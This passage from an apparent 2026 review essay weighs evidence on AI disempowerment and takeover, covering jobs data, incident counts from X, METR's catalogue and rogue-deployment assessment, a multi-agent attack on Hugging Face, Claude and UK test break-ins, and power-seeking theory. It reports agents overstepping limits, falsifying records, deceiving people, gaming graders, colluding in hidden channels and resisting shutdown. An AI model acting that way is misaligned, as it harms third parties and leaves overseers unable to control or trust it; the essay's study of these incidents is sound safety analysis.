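The timing of the fall also suggests other causes. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs within months, and they blame interest rates and cuts at large technology companies. These causes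 explain the early part of the decline better than the later part, when AI was far more capable.

By contrast, the newest figures show job openings rising in two fields where AI seems most likely to replace people. In October 2026, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, according to the official survey reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Layoffs stayed near their historic low, at 1% of jobs. One month of openings can't settle the matter, since an opening is not yet a hire and the overall hiring rate did not change. The share of workers who quit their jobs fell slightly to 2.1%. This share is a better guide to bargaining power, because people tend to quit when they expect to find another job, but they also quit less when interest rates rise and employers become cautious.

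Job losses to AI, even if measured perfectly, would be weak evidence about its influence, because a machine can replace workers without taking over decisions, as combine harvesters did on farms. AI can also gain influence without any job losses, for example when an insurer keeps all its claims handlers but they now approve whatever the system recommends. Adoption figures have a similar weakness. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to a survey that Armstrong and Shah cite, but the figure doesn't distinguish employees who have AI shorten an email from those who let it choose whom to hire.

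### Whether the process has begun

Supporters of the theory can point out that its early stages should look much like the present. Workers are moving into supervision, AI companies are letting agents do long stretches of research, and young people are finding fewer of the jobs where they would learn to supervise. If those jobs disappear, companies will have fewer people in ten years who can tell when a system is wrong. No single employer has a reason to train people its competitors may later hire. On this reading, by the time there was clear evidence that people had lost influence, the loss would be difficult to reverse.

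The same facts would appear if this theory were false. Computers also moved many people from doing calculations to checking them, and citizens did not lose control of their governments as a result. The argument needs evidence that companies or states have become less responsive to people because they need people less, and neither the MIT study nor the job figures provide any. In the cases above, lawyers, tribunals, courts and ministers kept the power to overrule the software. Some used that power late, more from a lack of will or attention than a lack of ability.

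Workers can also lose influence without AI systems gaining it. If an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers with agents, its executives no longer need the cooperation of people who could object, leak documents or strike. The executives gain power, and the agents carry out their wishes. In a milder example from the MIT study, Tau gave shop staff a chatbot for questions about stock, and some used it to ask about their insecurities at work and tensions in their teams. Armstrong and Shah note that this gave managers feedback they might never have heard otherwise.

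Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could pass to a small group of people first, but they doubt that it would stay there, because owners and executives would also be competing, and those who insisted on making decisions themselves would lose to those who let AI make them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has similarly argued that owning capital will not protect people from disempowerment. However, shareholders have delegated to professional managers for more than a century and can still dismiss them, partly because other managers are available and courts enforce shareholders' rights. The insurer's executives are in a similar position as long as they can replace the AI agents with a rival's product or with people. If both options would bankrupt the company, the executives are still formally in charge of the decisions but can no longer change who makes them.

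## Agents that go beyond their instructions

Takeover forecasts, unlike forecasts of gradual disempowerment, depend on agents acting against their owners' wishes, so the relevant evidence is what agents have done without being asked. In 2026 that evidence grew from scattered anecdotes to large numbers of recorded cases and several serious incidents. In most of them, an agent broke a rule to finish an assigned task.

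### Counting incidents from posts on X

The largest public count of such cases comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in ordinary use, because an agent in an experiment may notice it is being tested, or may misbehave only because the experimenters pushed it to. They collected 3,391,950 posts on X from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a word suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

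An inexpensive language model then removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with misbehaving AI. It was instructed to keep any doubtful posts, and it kept 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read each of these, including screenshots, and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's intentions or concealed something, and an ordinary error had to be the less likely explanation. Excluding experiments, 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many described the same event, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The researchers found no catastrophic case.

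The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, much faster than the number of posts on the subject:

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

More talk about rogue AI therefore can't explain the whole rise, but more use of agents might. Nobody knows how many tasks people gave to agents in the first or last month, so the count can't be turned into a rate. If people gave agents five times as much work in the last month, the chance of an incident per task did not change. Such growth is plausible, since several coding models and OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, came out during those five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use among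 the possible causes, along with more capable models, changes in what users report, and a greater tendency to misbehave.

Reporting bias affects the count more than the trend. People on X are more likely than most to be programmers or AI enthusiasts, and they post dramatic incidents. Employees often can't publish transcripts from work, and users can't post about conduct that an agent successfully hides from them. For these reasons, the researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher.

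Scoring errors could instead have made the count too high. The researchers tested Claude's scores on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude reached 0.77 with the experts' consensus, and the experts reached 0.70 with each other. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include many real examples, while fewer than 1 in 200 of the screened posts qualified. If Claude wrongly passed one screened post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes, and 52 posts are too few to rule out an error rate that low. However, at a constant error rate, the number of mistakes would have grown only as fast as the number of posts, so they would not produce a fivefold rise.

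A bigger difficulty is that the 698 incidents are not necessarily scheming. Scheming combines an unintended goal with concealment, but the study counts an incident as "scheming-related" if it shows either one. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, which was disobedient but not concealed. Another came much closer to scheming when it invented a message in which the user approved the release of a website, released it, and then insisted that the user had written the message. Grok told someone for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, but chatbots can make things up without any plan to deceive.

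Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably tell scheming from a failure to understand or remember instructions. The most harmful cases are among the hardest to classify. A coding agent destroyed the servers that held two and a half years of students' work, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Both may have been mistakes rather than scheming. Most of the other harm was small or reversible, partly because agents worked mainly with code and data that had backups.

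The Centre has continued to count incidents, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Centre's observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. In one, an Australian's OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a morning class so that its user could have the place. Software developers reported most of the year's incidents, and most did little harm, but the observatory rated a growing share as more severe.

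The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact incident counts as 158 in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. An entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), calls the July figure a record. But the month to 12 March had 319 incidents, and both periods averaged about ten a day. If the total for the year runs to the end of July, the monthly average is about 238, which would make June unusually quiet. The steep winter rise apparently did not continue, unless the observatory changed its method between March and July.

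### METR's catalogue and risk report

METR, the evaluator that developed the time horizon measure, has assembled a smaller collection with better evidence for each case, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. A Claude model scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid discovery. The scores depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent.

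Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so METR concluded that routine monitoring, if used, could have caught all the incidents.

The catalogue can't show how common such conduct is. METR chose 18 of the incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The many Claude cases reflect Anthropic's habit of publishing them and don't show that Claude misbehaves more than other models. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, and it believes that most of the 24 cases published by Anthropic and OpenAI happened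 in real use. It also says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which assessed agents used inside AI companies. These agents matter because they are often more capable than public ones and can have access to the company's own code and computers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

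METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed their means (the harmful things they were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents throughout this period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, and surviving a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond anything METR had seen agents do.

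The finding is about what could plausibly have happened in those weeks, and METR does not claim that it did happen. The finding applies only to a short period, because METR expected the robustness of a possible rogue deployment to increase substantially within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR is unusually open about how its dependence on the companies shaped the report. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. The companies could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final text. None of this is a reason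 to think the main conclusion is wrong, but the omissions would tend to make the companies look better.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model it described as highly persistent. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on a practice target. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers.

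The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores. The test mistakenly included tasks that nobody could complete, and many of the first agents to look for a way to cheat had received one of these. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scoring program would also read their records to check how they had done it. They therefore tried to find out how the scoring worked, and they expected to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

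Some agents also tried to conceal what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries on a small scale. In every case METR saw, the agent's written reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about oversight, because a false record misleads a human investigator just as well, and METR could not rule out that it had missed larger falsifications.

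The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared channel for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At least one judged the plan malicious and stayed out. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that after OpenAI deleted the channel, its agents created a new one and resumed working together.

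METR's account has limits too. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. They could not question the internal model most responsible for the attack. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove private information from the report. The agreed scope also excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse.

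### Four break-ins by Claude models

In the four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September, four Claude models each worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours across seven test runs. Their task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had connected them to it by mistake.

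Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did the most harm. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic restarted that run from earlier points, the model usually continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

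Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind about how much those statements proved. When it restarted Mythos 5 with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more readily but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

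Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also found no attempt to hide evidence, although in later questioning Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Unlike the counts from X, Anthropic's count comes with the total number of transcripts searched. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, so incidents of this kind are very rare in Anthropic's records. The search provides little evidence about misconduct that doesn't involve the internet, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the situation. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful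 action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### The British tests

From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on two hacking challenges, in 122 runs with the developers' safety filters switched off. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. Scientific American reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the intended limits, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

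In the worst run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated software project for part of its challenge and tried to get malicious code into it. It looked up the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented names, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved of the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and the Institute knows of no harm to anyone. In passages of its technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the Institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

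Mythos 5 was again trying to solve the exercise, but this time it deceived people and covered its tracks. Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that people had asked a system to hack and it hacked. She thinks talk of going rogue hides the human decisions involved. Schneier (2026) read the published instructions and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules but had not broken them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, points out that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful, even though the developers would pay a great deal to stop it.

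Mitchell and Schneier are right that the run can be explained without assuming a hidden agenda. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended, so bad instructions and impossible tasks don't explain every case. Hobbhahn's point also holds even if the agents were only exploiting loopholes, because an employer who has to foresee every loophole can't leave an agent unsupervised.

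### Tests and ordinary use

All the summer break-ins happened in tests where people had told the models to attack something and had removed the usual safety filters. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, and OpenAI said that the British tests did not reflect ordinary conditions. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the counts from X are mostly consistent with it. In everyday use, agents have deleted files, ignored orders to stop and lied about finishing work, but the observatory's reports contain nothing on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

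An agent that removes a stranger from a gym waiting list and an agent that attacks a company to improve a test score have a similar fault, because both put the task ahead of everyone outside it. The damage differs largely because the agents had different access and different instructions. As people connect agents to payments, health records or power grids, the same fault will do more damage.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, rates such events on a five-level scale. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 5 as a fundamental failure of the means of control, in which corrective measures don't work. IST published its rating on 6 August, almost three weeks before METR described how many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so the rating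 may be a little low. Still, the attack ended within days, and Hugging Face cut the agents off.

The public record also covers only a fraction of what companies have seen. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these may turn out to be trivial, but the companies may hold a hundred times as many cases as are public, so a rise in the public count from 158 to 306 in a month means little.

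### Conduct aimed at people

Very little of this misconduct was an attempt to influence people. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and three of the four Claude models in Anthropic's incidents are known only to have broken into computers. The fourth, Mythos 5, also published a package that outsiders installed without knowing what it was. The clear exceptions are the British case and the one incident from X that scored 8 out of 9.

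That incident began when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. A volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, turned it down. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. The incident was the top case in a study of scheming, even though the agent pressured Shambaugh openly.

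In both exceptions, a person was blocking an agent's task and the agent tried to get around them. Neither agent was seeking lasting influence, and nor were most of the agents that lied to users in the counts from X. An agent that falsely claims to have saved a file changes what its user believes, but apparently to make its work look finished.

One report comes closer to what takeover forecasts describe. An agent recommended a technical design in which it would keep the central role, and when its user challenged the advice, it admitted to a "control bias". This confession is weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. But if the bias was real, few users would notice others like it, and a search for screenshots of alarming behaviour would rarely find them. The small number of such reports is therefore better evidence that agents rarely pressure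 people openly than that they rarely give slanted advice.

### What groups add

The agents that attacked Hugging Face put a lot of pressure on one another. One became a coordinator and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the shared channel. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to join experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the other agents. Some agreed. METR thinks the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

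The group was less capable than its size suggests. Agents duplicated work and argued over shared tools, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to cheat the scoring program. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody was checking, and a single careful agent might have discovered this by submitting its answer.

Agents can also help each other without working at the same time. In the British tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used. Containing that kind of cooperation requires clearing away what each agent leaves behind, as well as keeping agents apart while they run.

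Groups of agents may also behave worse because each agent leaves the checking to the others, as people sometimes do when they share responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. If it happens in teams of agents, putting one of them in charge of safety might help. The high turnout for the Hugging Face attack would fit this pattern, but those agents said they took part because they should help their peers.

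Agents that never cooperate could still produce a bad result together if each serves a different user and they compete for something scarce, such as places in the gym's morning class. One member with an aggressive agent got a place, but if every member had such an agent, the agents might spend all night removing each other's users from the list.

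## Whether capable agents would seek power

In most of the 2026 incidents, agents broke rules to finish a task or improve a score, and very few tried to gain influence over people. Takeover forecasts assume that more capable agents will try to, but forecasts of gradual disempowerment do not. The usual reason for expecting agents to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that delivers parcels and one that proves theorems will both fail if somebody switches them off, so both have a reason to keep running. Money, computing power, information and freedom from interference are useful in the same way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) builds on this idea to argue that strategic and intelligent agents would by default have incentives to gain and keep power, and that people could end up permanently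 disempowered.

A small example occurred in one of the break-ins that Anthropic analysed. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its malicious package, and it needed a phone number to get the address. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued the attack. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money, but it looked for some because that would have helped with its task.

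### A mathematical definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and it always makes the best possible choices. They define the power of a state as the average value the agent could achieve from there, across many possible reward functions:

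POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

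Suppose an agent at a fork can go left and be switched off for good, or go right into a corridor and then settle in any one of three rooms. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The average reward for being off is 1/2, so that state has a power of 1/2. From the corridor, the agent can pick the best of the three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the corridor has a power of 3/4.

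Consider an agent that can go left and be shut off, or end up in one of three rooms. If it cares only about where it ends up, it will go left only if being off has the highest reward of the four outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, three-quarters of these agents avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, 99% would avoid it. They do so because most of the outcomes that could be best require staying on, even though none of the reward functions includes a reward for survival itself.

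The theorem holds even if the rewards are not random numbers of this kind. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only six of those ways give the highest reward to being off. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They conclude that agents maximising their average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

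### How much power would be catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this leads to catastrophe only if agents also pursue power, and pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. He wants his salary because money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a 2024 review of such arguments, calls the argument from powerful goal-directed agents suggestive but "not watertight", and sets a high burden of proof for a claim that everything will be destroyed.

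Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also commit dozens of other crimes against her, so most ways of reassigning his values among these actions would favour a crime. He is still unlikely to commit one because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an agent's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

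In another objection, he imagines Dreamland, a region that an agent can never leave but in which it can move freely between harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces the off state in the example above and has four states, the best of the seven outcomes lies there in 4/7 of cases (57%). With 97 states, the figure is 97%. If the counting argument works, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it fails because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. A defender could plausibly reply that real-world outcomes differ in ways that matter to most agents, but this reply relies on a claim about what agents value, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

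Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly stated goal to disaster. He reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model can evidently do something it recognises as wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and went ahead. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business test, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Both offences were far less serious than disempowering humanity, though, so they don't refute Thorstad's claim that models would stop short of disaster.

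### Power as a goal that depends on other goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea of instrumental convergence. He considers agents that choose whatever gives them the best expected result, with goals drawn at random without favouring any outcome. If one position lets such an agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position also improves the agent's control over every outcome, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

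Real choices usually involve tradeoffs, and the theory often makes no prediction about them. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two kinds of power. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one prefers the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't rank the two by power in a way that predicts its choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of this kind exists.

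The problem largely disappears near absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. It predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

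Current agents have no realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power, so their failure to seek it is weak evidence about agents that would have such a chance. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals are anything like random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train the desire for power out of them.

### Replies about trained agents

Two later papers respond to the complaint that the original theorem applies only to perfect agents with arbitrary goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result also holds for imperfect agents if they are retargetable, meaning that a change in their settings can redirect them to other outcomes. Suppose the agent at the fork picks the best of the four outcomes 70% of the time and otherwise chooses one at random. Averaged over all the ways of assigning the rewards, it still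 avoids shutdown three-quarters of the time.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) shows that an agent can do well in training and still have a goal that makes it avoid shutdown later. If the agent never reached the off state in training, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state it can keep returning to would not change its training score. This partly answers Thorstad's objection that the original model leaves out learning. The result shows that training allows such a goal, but how often training produces one depends on the paper's assumptions. Developers can also include shutdown in training, which would reduce the problem but not cover every new situation.

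*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a desire for power could survive training. An agent that wanted power and expected punishment for showing it would behave well and earn high rewards, and those rewards would strengthen the goals behind its good behaviour. Once the agent noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. The argument is coherent, but it makes good behaviour compatible with almost any motive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

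### Three explanations of misconduct

There are at least three possible motives for the misconduct in the 2026 incidents. The agents may simply have pursued their tasks without restraint. They may have learned in training to game whatever grades their work. Or they may want influence for its own sake, or for some longer-term goal, and see each task as an opportunity. All three could produce the same broken rule, but they lead to different predictions:

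| Motive | If influence would not help the task | If the agent believes nobody is scoring | As capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained task pursuit | It ignores influence | It still breaks rules to finish | It needs fewer shortcuts, but each can do more damage |
| Gaming the grading | It ignores influence unless this would raise its score | It mostly stops cheating | Its cheating is harder to detect, and it may gain control of the scoring |
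| Desire for influence | It takes influence when the risk is low | It acts more freely if it also thinks nobody is watching | It behaves well until it expects to succeed |

An agent's behavior here depends more on whether it believes it is being checked than on whether it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on. An agent in ordinary use may likewise act as though somebody is grading it, so the prediction that cheating stops is less certain than it appears in the table.

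Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares an agent that seeks reward with one that seeks influence over what AI systems do after training. The reward-seeker wants a high score on the current task. It should be fairly easy to notice, because it will take that score even if its developers then retrain it. The influence-seeker will give up reward to stay in use. Takeover doesn't strictly require a desire for influence, though. If a reward-seeker regarded its whole period of use as one long task, seizing control could become its best way to secure a high score.

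### Tests that separate the motives

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget fell short. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. The researchers varied the conditions in eight ways, for example by blocking the official route or permitting the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. More capable models have come out since.

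Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Models took a permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful, but only once when it was useless. A review of the transcripts found that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first.

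These results fit unrestrained task pursuit much better than a desire for influence, because a model that wanted resources for their own sake should have taken them when they were free and permitted. But the prizes were small, and a patient agent with large ambitions might not bother with 500 cloud credits. The test also can't distinguish task pursuit from gaming the grading, since finishing the task would satisfy either motive.

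The Hugging Face attack helps to distinguish wanting the answer from wanting the grade. METR reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked on any task in the test, and that they then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept it. An agent that wanted only the answer could have submitted it and stopped. This is good evidence that many of the agents cared about the grade, although they may have thought that passing the check was part of the task.

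The Claude incidents suggest other motives. Anthropic attributes them mainly to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Claude Opus 4.7 may also have partly misunderstood what it was allowed to do. When Anthropic reran parts of its attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead far less often. A desire for influence or a learned habit of cheating would not easily explain that change. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is more pessimistic about the wider record, describing current misconduct as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like the pursuit of good results in training and tests. According to the paper, agents with that motive are safer in many ways than classic schemers, which behave like intelligent adversaries.

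In a more direct experiment, which Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment and see what it does. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker should decline, because maximizing its reward could lead the developers not to deploy it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it has little reason to. If developers then trained the model to stop maximizing its reward this way, it might learn to distrust such offers instead.

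Developers could also ask a model to monitor a copy of itself. A reward-seeker would probably report the copy's misconduct, since its own score depends on good monitoring, whereas schemers might protect each other. But a reward-seeker might stop reporting once attacks became so subtle that it no longer expected a reward for exposing them.

### What staged tests can show

Many of the best-known examples of AI misconduct come from tests that researchers designed to tempt the model. Critics object that these tests, especially those with strong prompting, show that models can misbehave but not that they tend to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while doing simple maths tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later attributed much of this behaviour to unclear instructions. Models may also play the part that a fictional scenario seems to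 call for. Hopman and others studied more realistic situations and found that scheming was rare but highly sensitive to phrases in the instructions that encouraged independent action.

Some tests examine a model's written answers instead of its actions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses another model to judge answers from OLMo-3, at different stages of its training, for reasoning about matters such as evading shutdown or copying itself. The paper acknowledges that such answers can't establish that the model has a corresponding goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts.

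A model that recognises a test may also behave better. In *Instrumental Choices*, reviewers found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in one of those 11. In one transcript, Gemini wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing "an alignment test". The researchers can't tell how often models recognised the test without writing it down.

Staged tests are still useful because they can reveal what a model could do if a dangerous motive arose, and waiting for a real case could allow serious harm. But they can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5, because none had combined conflicting signs about whether the setting was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. The break-ins happened on real systems, so they can't be dismissed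 as showing only what the models could do in a fictional scenario.

The lower rates of harmful action in Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic reports that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, which suggests a real improvement. But Redwood Research warns that removing the misconduct developers can see may favour agents that seek influence more patiently. Keeping a test out of training helps developers detect a model that has only learned to pass familiar tests, but a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could still pass.

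## What limits or reverses AI influence

An AI agent could not keep power if people noticed in time and switched it off. Forecasts of lasting influence therefore depend on people failing to notice the problem, failing to agree on a response, or acting too late. People quickly noticed the break-ins of summer 2026, and officials from both American parties began investigations within months. These officials have not agreed on what to do, and so far they have imposed few binding limits on AI companies.

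### Resistance from society

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued that scenarios in which AI gains influence gradually leave out much of how societies react to technology. Feedback can speed up the spread of AI, as when companies that profit from it lobby against limits, or slow it down, as when people who lose work to it vote for limits. Jedlička finds only the accelerating kind in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, and in a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms build up until society collapses.

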